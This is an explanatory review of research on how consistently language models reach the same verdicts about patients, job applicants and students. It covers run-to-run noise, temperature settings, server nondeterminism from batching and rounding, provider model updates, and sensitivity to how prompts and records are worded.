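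This makes a real bias easy to miss. Suppose a model would admit a patient in 50% of runs, but in 60% when the record lists a different race. Two runs on the first record disagree 50% of the time. A run on the first record and a run on the second also disagree 50% of the time, so counting disagreements doesn't reveal the ten-point bias.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend looking at the direction of the changes instead. Noise moves verdicts from yes to no as often as from no to yes, while a bias that favours one group moves more of them one way. Young and Matthews compared average verdicts for different groups, which also preserves direction. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Changing the patient's identity typically altered verdicts only half a percentage point more often than running the same prompt again.

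### Chest pain: a new formula in each session

An earlier study, *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* (Heston and Lewis, 2024), found a different kind of variation. Heston and Lewis simulated 10,000 patients using the seven yes-or-no facts in the TIMI score, a heart-risk checklist that gives one point for each fact. In five separate sessions, they uploaded the full dataset to the September 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 and asked it to score every patient and state the weight it had given each fact. They did the same for the HEART score, which uses five facts.

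ChatGPT-4's score reportedly differed from the official score in 45% of cases for TIMI and 48% for HEART. These percentages don't measure how much the model's scores varied between sessions, because they could have been just as high if all five sessions had produced identical results.

The sessions differed because the weights varied between them. Within each session, the model applied one set of weights to all 10,000 patients, so two patients with the same facts got the same score.

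The effect on one patient can be large. A patient with repeated severe angina, changes on the electrocardiogram and a positive blood marker for heart damage, but none of the other four facts, has an official TIMI score of 3. The same patient would score 4.2 in the fourth session, where each of these facts had a weight of 1.4, and 2.1 in the fifth, where each had a weight of 0.7. Recent aspirin use, which adds a point in TIMI, added 0.7 points in the fifth session and subtracted 0.35 in the fourth.

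Even so, the scores from any two TIMI sessions correlated at .82 to .96, as one would expect from Dawes's work on weights. When Heston and Lewis gave the model 44 facts from the patient's history and examination, with no official score to imitate, the correlation fell to about .6.

These sessions resemble five clinicians who each follow their own steady policy. Saving the weights from one session and reusing them would have eliminated the noise, though those weights might be bad. This isn't possible with a model that reads one patient's notes at a time, because it forms a new judgment in every run.

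### Job applicants

The clearest measurements on recent models come from hiring. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, ran 572 CVs seven times through two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models graded each CV against a job description on seven criteria, such as required skills and experience. A fixed calculation turned the grades into a score from 0 to 100, a label of "fit" or "not fit", and a ranking within pools of 41 to 65 applicants.

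The study also tested two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which read the same text but return a probability for each permitted answer without writing anything.

| Model | Reliability | Typical spread of one CV's scores | Labels that differ from the CV's usual one | Places in the top five that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | .942 | 4.1 points | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | .987 | 1.4 points | 1.7% | 18.3% |
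| JEV | .999 | 0.5 points | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 1.000 | 0 points | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's reliability, measured here as an intraclass correlation (ICC), is almost perfect, and noise would reduce its validity by less than 1%. Yet when the researchers compared each run's shortlist with the five applicants who had the highest average scores over all seven runs, nearly one in five places differed. Two single runs could well differ more from each other, because an average is less noisy than a single run.

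Part of the instability comes from ties. The two GPT models chose a single grade for each criterion, so many applicants had the same total, and a small change in one grade could move someone past several others. JEV's probabilities produced finer distinctions.

Since the calculation was fixed, all the noise came from the grades. Laya's result shows that a model can read a CV written in ordinary prose and still return exactly the same score each time, as a conventional formula would. The result does not show whether the model chooses good applicants.

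### Students, customers and counselling sessions

Some tasks produce almost no variation. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 122 short patient summaries written by medical students. Each model marked every summary five times with each of four prompts, at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4 gave practically the same marks every time. Mistral 7B, a small model, was much less consistent, with a Fleiss' kappa between .32 and .52, depending on the prompt. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of exact agreement, is 1 when all marks match and 0 when they match only as often as they would by chance.

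Mistral 7B's ICC was still at least .88. A mark that is off by one lowers an ICC less than a mark that is off by two, but both count equally as disagreement in this kappa. The ICC can therefore be high even when many marks change slightly.

Claude was the most repeatable model, but with the best prompt its marks matched the experts' 71% of the time, compared with 77% for Mistral Large.

*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) reports similar stability on a much larger set of texts. A model read comments from 11,020 sports fans and estimated how each fan would rate the experience. It gave 81% of the fans the same rating in all three runs. Between pairs of runs, 13% of ratings differed, but 99.9% were within one point of each other, and the correlation was .992.

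Evidence from mental health is more indirect. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), four models repeatedly scored simulated counselling sessions, and the reliability of a single run ranged from .33 to .96 across models and scales. The models judged the counselling, not a patient's condition or risk. Highly reliable scores could still be biased, as some were systematically higher than those of an expert panel.

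### What the measures leave out

Reliability can be very low even when verdicts vary little between runs. *Same child, different risk* asked seven models about the causes of childhood obesity three times, and their reliability (ICC) ranged from −.40 to .43. If a model gives nearly the same score to everything it rates, there is little real difference between items to detect, and one small change between runs can push the estimate to zero or below. DeepSeek, whose scores were nearly uniform, had the lowest ICC, −.40. Each ICC was also based on only six topics. A disagreement rate avoids this problem because it counts changed verdicts directly, but it gives a perfect score to a model that always says yes.

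Technical details can make a model look more or less consistent than it is. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that some services store answers and return the stored copy when a request is repeated. A researcher would then measure perfect repeatability without running the model twice. A provider may also update a model without announcing it, so two requests that look identical go to different models.

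*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures for medical models that write diagnoses in prose. It takes two definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement between runs under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance, in this case five prompts for different styles of diagnostic reasoning.

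To compare whole answers, they convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The repeatability score is

(average similarity + 1) ÷ 2

A second score uses the model's probabilities for the next word. It is higher when the model concentrates its probability on one word instead of spreading it over many.

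The framework is better suited to comparing how stable explanations are than to predicting how many patients would get a different verdict, because neither score measures how often verdicts differ. Two long answers may discuss the same symptoms and be similar overall but reach different diagnoses. The second score also counts uncertainty over phrasing that has no effect on the diagnosis.

One of the study's results is still useful because the study was large. Three models worked through 518 exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease, 100 times with each of the five prompts. With four of the prompts, ChatGPT-4's correct diagnoses on the exam questions were no more repeatable than its wrong ones. With the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, the second score was higher when the diagnosis was correct. Getting the same diagnosis in several runs is therefore not strong evidence that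 it is right.

### Professionals who rate the same case twice

People also change their verdicts when they judge the same case again. In *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, assessors used a structured guide to judge the risk of extremist violence and later rated 30 cases again. Reliability was .83 for the final risk judgment and .64 to .88 for the separate areas of risk. In *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, 61 raters judged the value of hospital pharmacists' interventions twice, 14 days apart. Their reliability was .74 for clinical value and above .60 for economic and organisational value.

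Two other studies show how often raters give exactly the same rating twice. In *Psychometric properties of the Calgary Cambridge guides to assess communication skills*, examiners marked medical students' conversations with patients twice. Their total scores correlated at .75, but their two marks on a single item were identical in only 34% to 67% of cases. They were most consistent on whether the student summed up briefly at the end and least consistent on whether the student identified the patient's problems, which is much harder to define. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, experts estimated the chance that a patient who died after doctors withdrew life support would otherwise have recovered. Of 34 repeated assessments, at least half matched the first one and at least a quarter differed from it by at least one level.

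The GPT-6 models' reliabilities of .94 and .99 look good next to these figures. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and reliability depends on how varied the cases are. Professionals who remember their first answer will also appear more consistent than they are, while a model that starts afresh has no memory of its earlier answer. Still, a capable model with fixed settings probably repeats its own verdicts more often than a professional does. This does not hold for every model, as the small models with disagreement rates above 20% show.

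Professionals also disagree with one another. In the study of pharmacists' interventions, raters agreed poorly with each other on all three kinds of value, even though each rater was fairly consistent.

Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises an experiment in which people and language models faced the same choices involving risk and trade-offs. When a scenario was repeated exactly, the models were far more consistent than people. They also reacted more sharply than people to small changes, including ones that people barely noticed.

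## What low temperature removes and what it leaves

Lowering the temperature is the obvious way to reduce noise between identical runs. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable word, so in principle no randomness remains.

### How temperature works

The probabilities from which the software draws each word begin as raw scores. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, explain that the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of words and word fragments. The temperature, T, enters when the software converts the scores into probabilities:

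probability of a word = exp(score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all words

Suppose a model must answer "shortlist" or "reject" about a job applicant, and it gives "shortlist" a score of 2.2 and "reject" a score of 2.0. The software divides these scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the difference of 0.2 makes "shortlist" exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22 times as probable as "reject", so its probability is .55. At 0.5, the difference doubles to 0.4 and the probability rises to about .60. At 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and the probability is .73. Division by zero is undefined, so at a temperature of zero the software takes the word with the highest score, which gives "shortlist" a probability of 1.

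How much noise a low temperature removes depends on how close the case was. The table uses the formula to calculate the disagreement rate for each of three applicants.

| Probability of "shortlist" at temperature 1 | Disagreement at 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.2 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .55 | 50% | 48% | 39% | 0% |
| .70 | 42% | 26% | 3% | 0% |
| .90 | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% | 0% |

A temperature of 0.2 practically eliminates noise for the most clear-cut of the three applicants but leaves most of it for the most borderline one. Borderline people account for most of the noise to begin with, so a low temperature above zero helps least with the noisiest judgments.

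### Long answers

The table assumes that the verdict is the only word the model writes. A model that reasons in writing may sample thousands of words before its verdict, and an early difference can change everything that follows. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support system that, given the same message, might ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account in another, and pass the case to a human in a third.

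When a model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, temperature zero can also produce a verdict that the model reaches in only a minority of runs at temperature 1. For example, an applicant might have good references and a two-year gap in employment. At temperature 1, the model's reasoning begins with the gap in 40% of runs, with the references in 30% and with the applicant's qualifications in 30%. When it begins with the gap, the model rejects the applicant 90% of the time. Otherwise it shortlists the applicant 90% of the time. Overall, it shortlists the applicant in .4 × .1 + .6 × .9 = 58% of runs. At temperature zero, the model takes the most probable word at each step, so its reasoning always begins with the gap and it will probably reject the applicant every time.

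Another way to make runs repeatable is to fix the seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of draws, so a run can be repeated exactly at any temperature. Hydari and Iqbal add that this works only if the model, input, settings and details of the arithmetic also stay the same.

With long answers, fixing the seed just repeats one of the answers that chance could have produced, and that answer is no more accurate on average than one from any other single run. The attenuation formula, which relates accuracy to reliability, would be misleading here because it assumes that the noise in two runs is independent, while two runs with the same seed share the same random error. Their scores would correlate perfectly even if a different seed would change many of the verdicts.

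### Disagreement at temperature zero

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested temperature zero in their study of emergency decisions about invented patients. They ran four models on a laptop, with five runs per patient, and later ran a fifth model, gpt-oss-20b, on Groq's servers.

| Model | Where it ran | Disagreement at ordinary temperature | At temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Laptop | 21.5% | 0% |
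| Mistral 7B | Laptop | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Laptop | 2.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Laptop | 23.8% | 2.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Groq's servers | 10.0% | 2.4% |

Self-disagreement fell to zero in three of the laptop models, including Llama 3.1, which had been one of the two noisiest in the study. It fell by 89% in Phi-3 Mini. Some of Phi-3 Mini's answers failed a format check, and the study's software repeated those calls at a temperature of 0.2, but Bellibatlu and colleagues have no explanation for the remaining disagreement.

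Temperature zero removed about three-quarters of the noise from the hosted model. With only sixteen patients, the true reduction on a similar set of cases could be anywhere from 43% to 100%. But 22 pairs of runs still differed, all on admission or referral, which is enough to show that Groq's service did not always return the same output for the same input. Over 400 calls, the service also returned 48 different "system fingerprints", or labels for the server's configuration, so requests that looked identical to the researchers were going to many different set-ups.

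### Why a hosted model can vary at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the rest away, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in shuffled orders and got 102 different totals, although their true sum is zero.

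Horace He shows that the variation left at low temperature does not come from a graphics chip adding up the results of simultaneous calculations in whatever order they finish, which is a common explanation. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times on such a chip gives exactly the same result each time.

The order of addition changes because of other users. A server processes several requests together in a batch to make full use of its chips, and the batch size depends on how busy the service is. The software uses the fastest way to split up the sums for each batch size, and different splits add the numbers in different orders. The scores for one patient can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although no information passes between the requests.

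These rounding differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change the model's choice when two words have almost the same score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's choice of next word when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. At each of these steps, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which for two options means odds closer than about 51 to 49. When the model processed the same text alone a second time, none of its choices changed.

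The number format matters too. In a separate comparison, no choices changed with 32-bit numbers, 45 changed with float16, a 16-bit format, and 320 changed with bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format. In bfloat16, the difference between the top two scores occasionally shifted by as much as 0.375, which is enough to change which choice scores higher when the odds are 59 to 41. A shift that large could also change the result for the applicant with a .55 chance of "shortlist".

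If 0.2% of steps change and the steps are independent, a 500-word answer has about a 63% chance of containing at least one change, and the text after it can differ as well. In the demonstration by Thinking Machines, a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 words and word fragments, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

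*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern across 350 requests to a Llama model. The answer to a request processed alone and the answer to the same request processed alongside others usually matched for hundreds of words. Once a single word differed, the two answers rarely matched again for more than a few words.

Two differently worded assessments of a patient may reach the same conclusion, just as both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct because Queens is in New York City. The 2.4% that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured is therefore a better guide to the effect on decisions than the 80 different answers, though it comes from one model on one service.

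Rounding differences also exist at ordinary temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much they shift word probabilities in four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The shifts were similar across the models, largest for words with a probability between .1 and .9, and much smaller for words that were almost certain or almost impossible. Fu and colleagues expect the effect on ordinary sampled text not to be negligible. For a one-word verdict, however, a shift from .55 to .56 would change only one run in a hundred, while random sampling already makes two runs disagree about half the time.

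### Making a server deterministic

To fix this, Thinking Machines developed batch-invariant computation. The software adds numbers in the same order for each request regardless of the batch size, so the rounding never changes. With this method, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The deterministic software is slower because it does not use some of the shortcuts that suit particular batch sizes. A test with 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one component was improved. The deterministic code had not been heavily optimised.

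Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted batch-invariant computation. Gond and colleagues measured how much it slowed SGLang when only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer. The server had to process all eleven the slower way, and its output fell from 931 to 415 words and word fragments a second. This is an unfavourable case for the method, because the other ten requests gained nothing from it.

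Their own system, LLM-42, adds extra computation only for the requests that need it. It writes the answer in the usual fast way, then recalculates recent words in blocks of a fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. If the recalculation gives a different word, the system goes back to the last word that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. A related method, MarginGate, rechecks only the steps where the top two scores are close. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, this came to about 19% of steps for one Llama model. They also point out that calculating in 32-bit numbers prevented every change in their test, but roughly doubled memory use and computing time.

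Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the model instead of the server, penalising a small model during training whenever its top two scores were too close. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers that depended on the batch fell from 54% to 38%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The largest rounding shifts stayed as big as before, so answers could still change when the top two scores were close.

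The penalty also did not depend on which word was correct. It made the model more decisive without giving it better reasons, so it might not improve a model that judges patients.

A hospital that runs its own model can therefore make its output deterministic if it accepts a known slowdown. If the volume is low, processing one record at a time is enough. For a customer of a hosted service, determinism depends on what the provider offers.

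### A repeatable verdict can still be arbitrary

A deterministic model may still lack robustness, meaning that its verdict changes when irrelevant features of the input change. Suppose that rewording the instruction lowers the probability of "shortlist" from .55 to .48. At temperature 1, the model shortlists the applicant in seven fewer runs out of a hundred on average. As in the tests for bias, comparing one run of each wording would be unlikely to reveal the shift. At temperature 0, the model goes from always shortlisting the applicant to always rejecting them.

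A rewording that lowers the probability from .95 to .55 has a far larger effect on the model but leaves the verdict at temperature zero unchanged, because that verdict changes only when the probability crosses .50. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn against testing a system at temperature zero if it will run at a higher temperature in practice, since the two settings are different decision policies.

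This problem is not confined to invented numbers: the Llama model whose verdicts changed with filler words was already running this way.

Temperature zero also changes how many people get each verdict. If a hundred applicants each have a .55 chance of being shortlisted, a model at temperature 1 shortlists about 55 of them. At temperature zero it shortlists all hundred, and after the rewording it shortlists none. Random sampling is also unfair, because it treats similar applicants differently, but it does not turn a slight preference into a uniform policy. At temperature zero, a preference that comes from an accident of wording decides the verdict for everyone in the same position.

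A fixed verdict also hides how close the case was. An applicant with a .51 chance and one with a .99 chance get the same answer every time, while ten runs at an ordinary temperature would show the difference. Some services return the model's probabilities, which would show the difference in a single run. Fu and colleagues suggest using these probabilities to estimate how exposed an answer is to rounding differences.

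A reasoning model's probability for the final word can be misleading, because the model computes it after writing an argument for one side. For the applicant with the employment gap, the probability of "reject" could be .9 or higher in one run, even though 58% of ordinary runs end in "shortlist".

A formula with a cutoff also gives the same verdict every time on a close case, but a clinician can see from the score that the patient was one point below the cutoff.

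Repeatability still has practical value, even when the verdict is a poor one. A recruiter cannot keep rerunning a deterministic system until a favoured applicant succeeds, and an auditor can check that a recorded verdict came from the system.

### What users of hosted models can control

Many leading reasoning models no longer let users lower the temperature. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support custom temperatures. The model also does not return word probabilities, so users cannot see directly how close a verdict was.

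Anthropic's models have similar limits. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a restriction on sampling settings carries over from Claude Opus 5, and users cannot turn off the model's reasoning. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives 1.0 as the only temperature users can set and does not include a seed in its list of sampling settings. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many models, setting any temperature other than the default for Claude Fable 5.1 produces an error.

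A user who gets an error at least knows that the setting does not work. OpenRouter ignores a temperature set for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A hospital using the model through OpenRouter could set the temperature to zero, get no warning, and believe that it had removed the noise.

Some hosted models still accept a temperature setting. OpenAI's reasoning models generally do not, but a user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting one when its reasoning is switched off. Groq accepted temperature zero for gpt-oss-20b, which reasons in writing. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers can set both the temperature and the seed.

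Even a deterministic hosted model can give different outputs after its provider changes it. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models processed images, without changing their names. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A clinic that had tested either model on scanned records would have needed to repeat the test.

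Some model names are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses, and the company updated it in June, August and October 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for products that customers rely on.

Providers offer "snapshots", fixed versions of a model, to prevent such changes. Older OpenAI snapshots have a date in their names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, the undated "gpt-6-astra", so a customer cannot choose between dated versions.

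Providers also withdraw models, whereas nobody can withdraw a published formula. OpenAI, for example, announced that it would shut down gpt-5.2-chat-latest on 10 August 2026. An employer who had calibrated a cutoff on that model would have to choose a replacement and recalibrate the cutoff, and some applicants would get a different verdict from the new model on the same CV.

A hospital or employer can avoid forced changes by keeping a downloaded model, if it also keeps the same software and type of chip. Thinking Machines notes that changing either can alter the arithmetic. For hosted models, Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring the disagreement rate again whenever the service may have changed.

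## Rewording the instruction or the person's record

A hospital can keep the same model and settings and still get different verdicts for the same patient, because the text it sends to the model varies. Someone may ask the same question in other words, such as "Assign this patient a triage category" instead of "Which triage category fits this patient?" Nurses may also record the same facts differently, one in full sentences and another in abbreviations.

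The hospital can choose one wording of the instruction and use it for every patient. It has much less control over the wording of the records, which come from many writers and pass through different software. Two patients with the same facts can therefore get different verdicts from the same model and instruction.

### Nine prompts for the same casualties

*Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2024) measured how the instruction affected an early model, GPT-4, in September 2023. The model triaged 391 simulated disaster casualties using START, a flowchart that assigns each casualty a colour. Red means immediate treatment, yellow means delayed treatment, green means the person can walk, and black means the person is not expected to survive. Five disaster-medicine physicians wrote a total of nine prompts, working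 independently. The researchers ran every prompt ten times on every casualty at the default settings, which gave 35,190 triage decisions.

All ten runs gave the same colour in 49.3% of the 3,519 combinations of a prompt and a casualty, and they included both red and black in 2.8%. Across all nine prompts, only 27 casualties (6.9%) got the same colour in all 90 runs, and 40 got both red and black. Part of the drop from 49.3% to 6.9% occurs because 90 runs have more chances to differ than ten.

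The table compares the prompts. Accuracy is the share of decisions that matched the colour disaster-medicine specialists chose. For the last column, the researchers numbered the colours from 1 (red) to 4 (black) and took the difference between the highest and lowest number in each set of ten runs.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Average spread over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.0% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 71.8% | 0.46 |
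| 9 | 71.3% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68.7% | 0.66 |
| 7 | 66.8% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 63.1% | 0.72 |
| 6 | 60.6% | 0.53 |
| 8 | 54.4% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 46.7% | 1.27 |

Prompt 8 gave the most repeatable answers but was the second least accurate, so a hospital that chose its prompt by repeatability alone would have chosen badly. The best prompts came close to the 73% accuracy that an earlier meta-analysis found for people using START. However, the model made different mistakes from people, rating casualties as too urgent in 33% of decisions across all prompts, compared with 14% for people.

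START is a fixed procedure, so an ordinary program could apply its flowchart to coded observations, such as whether the casualty can walk, without noise.

### Why the prompt's share of the variation was small

Franc and colleagues used a method from manufacturing called gauge repeatability and reproducibility. In a factory, several workers measure the same parts several times with the same gauge. In this study, the casualties took the place of the parts, the prompts took the place of the workers, and the model was the gauge. The method splits the variation in the results into three shares:

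- repeatability, the variation between runs of one prompt on one casualty (14%);
- reproducibility, the variation between prompts on the same casualty (about 4%);
- differences between the casualties themselves (81%).

The choice of prompt can change accuracy by 25 percentage points yet account for only 4% of the variation. This is possible because every wrong colour lowers accuracy, whereas the 4% reflects how small the shifts in the average colour are compared with the differences between casualties.

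About nine in ten of the model's errors were towards greater urgency, so for a rough calculation, suppose that every error was exactly one colour too urgent. The model's ratings would then be 0.28 colours too urgent on average with the most accurate prompt and 0.53 with the least accurate. Across all nine prompts, these averages would have a variance of about 0.007, compared with 0.55 for the correct colours of the 391 casualties. Differences between prompts would therefore add only about 1% to the variation, even though the most and least accurate prompts differ by 25 points in accuracy.

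The method can also miss some effects of a prompt entirely, because in its usual form it compares only the workers' averages over all parts. A prompt that made half the casualties one colour too urgent and the other half one colour not urgent enough would have the same average as a perfect prompt. Its errors are pattern noise and would add nothing to the prompt's share.

The shares also depend on the sample. If the casualties were less varied, the same differences between prompts would make up a larger share. Someone choosing a prompt therefore learns more from its accuracy and the number of verdicts it changes than from these shares.

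The nine prompts may not have asked for exactly the same thing, because each physician decided independently how to describe the task. Franc and colleagues also caution that their sample of prompts was too small for firm conclusions about what makes a prompt work.

### Reworded instructions and newer models

Newer models depend less on the wording of the instruction, though some still react strongly. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of CVs for the same job. In some pairs, one candidate had one to three more relevant qualifications than the other, and in the rest, the two were equally qualified. The model could choose a candidate or abstain, and it was supposed to abstain when the two were equal.

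The researchers used three prompts: their original, one reworded by a person, and one reworded by a language model. They checked by hand that the meaning had stayed the same. The table shows results for five models on software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the stronger candidate: original | Model-reworded | Hand-reworded | Abstained on equals: original | Model-reworded | Hand-reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
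| GPT-5 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 98% | 88% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 72% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 93% | 90% | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 88% | 80% | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 87% | 69% | 37% | 33% | 89% |

On average, models chose the stronger candidate 6 percentage points less often with the hand-reworded prompt than with the original. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, fell from 96% to 69%. Castleman and colleagues describe the results as similar across prompts, which is fair for the average but not for Gemma 3 12B.

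Gemma almost never chose the weaker candidate with either prompt. Nearly all the choices of the stronger candidate that were lost with the rewording became abstentions, and Gemma also abstained much more often when the candidates were equal. The rewording seems to have made the model more likely to call a tie, but no worse at telling which candidate was stronger. For an employer, the main difference would be more cases for a person to decide.

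GPT-5 was right about 94% of pairs with each prompt, but not necessarily the same pairs. Since it was wrong about only 6% each time, switching prompts could have changed whether its choice was right for at most 12% of pairs.

Tests on medical tasks show a similar gap between strong and weak models. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) compared four equivalent prompts, written in different clinical styles, on models that read both images and text. In one experiment, agreement between the prompts was almost perfect for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, with a Fleiss' kappa of .96 and .95. Weaker open models were highly sensitive to the wording.

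The format of a prompt may matter less than how much detail it includes about the patient. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), single-paragraph and bullet-point prompts produced almost the same spread of recommendations. For one patient, the typical spread was about .55 with a short description and between .34 and .40 with a long one, in either format. These figures measure how much the recommendations varied within each format, not whether the two formats led to the same recommendations for the same patient.

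### Sensitivity that comes from scoring or unclear prompts

Some reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers scored the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the questions from six standard tests, using 12 differently worded prompts, and scored the answers in two ways.

Software traditionally scores a model's answers by looking for an exact form, or by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers regardless of what the model would write. A reworded prompt can lead the model to phrase a correct answer differently, and the software then marks it wrong. Hua and colleagues also had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

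When the mechanical method scored the answers to a set of science questions, the accuracy of the language model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more a product of the scoring than a flaw in the models.

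Their own data support this for average accuracy but much less for single answers. When people marked a sample of the answers by hand, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, with all 12 prompts. On the hardest science questions, the share was 52%. The models always took the most probable next word, so random sampling does not explain the changes. Because gains and losses can cancel out, a stable average may reassure someone comparing models on a test, but it should not reassure a patient who relies on a single answer.

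Mechanical scoring also cannot explain GPT-4's results on disaster triage, because 99.7% of its answers were a valid colour and nothing else.

Unclear prompts are another source of apparent sensitivity. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many studies use prompts that state neither the task nor the permitted answers. The model then gives all the permitted answers very low probabilities, and tiny differences between them decide the result. Pecher and colleagues compared ten such prompts with ten that gave clear instructions. For one Llama model on exam questions, clear instructions raised average accuracy from 44% to 57% and cut the standard deviation between prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6.

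Clear instructions did not always help. When the Llama models sorted news articles by topic and the researchers compared label probabilities, the clearer prompts did worse. Still, the main result fits Bellibatlu and colleagues' finding that, in emergency care, several models were noisiest on the decision whose prompt gave no criteria. If a hospital defines "urgent" in its prompt, the model's decisions should depend less on the exact phrasing.

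### The same patient in other words

The wording of records varies even when the instruction does not. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 200 medical exam questions, most of them built around a patient, in ten ways. These included expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday language, reordering sentences and changing active sentences to passive. Sixteen open models with up to 8 billion parameters then answered the original and rewritten questions.

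Between 7% and 17% of the rewrites changed the answer, depending on the model and the set of questions. Rephrasing the question itself and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones were among the most disruptive changes. Abbreviations and passive sentences usually had less effect. Overall, models with medical training were no more stable than general ones.

The effect looks larger when counting questions instead of rewrites. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewrite changed the answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Each question had about nine accepted rewrites, so even a small chance of a change per rewrite adds up.

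Alkaeed and colleagues took the most probable of the five answer letters as the model's answer, so noise between runs cannot have caused the changes. But this method is one of the mechanical scoring methods that Hua and colleagues criticise, and it may exaggerate the effect. The prompt did state the task and the permitted answers, which should limit the problem.

Larger models did much better in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical dilemmas. The researchers wrote 50 cases in which two recommendations were both medically reasonable, such as continuing intensive care for a very premature baby or switching to comfort care.

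The researchers picked out the phrases in each case that were relevant to the ethical choice, such as a statement of what the patient wants. They reworded one phrase at a time and left the rest of the case unchanged. The mildest versions changed about a fifth of the words in the phrase, and the strongest changed all of them. Each model judged each version ten times at a temperature of 1.

Chandak and colleagues ran the original case repeatedly to find the model's usual verdict, then counted how many runs on each reworded version departed from it. About 3% of runs gave a different verdict when the wording was unchanged. With reworded phrases, the average stayed below 9%, and the difference from the unchanged cases was not statistically significant. Heavier rewording had almost no more effect than light rewording.

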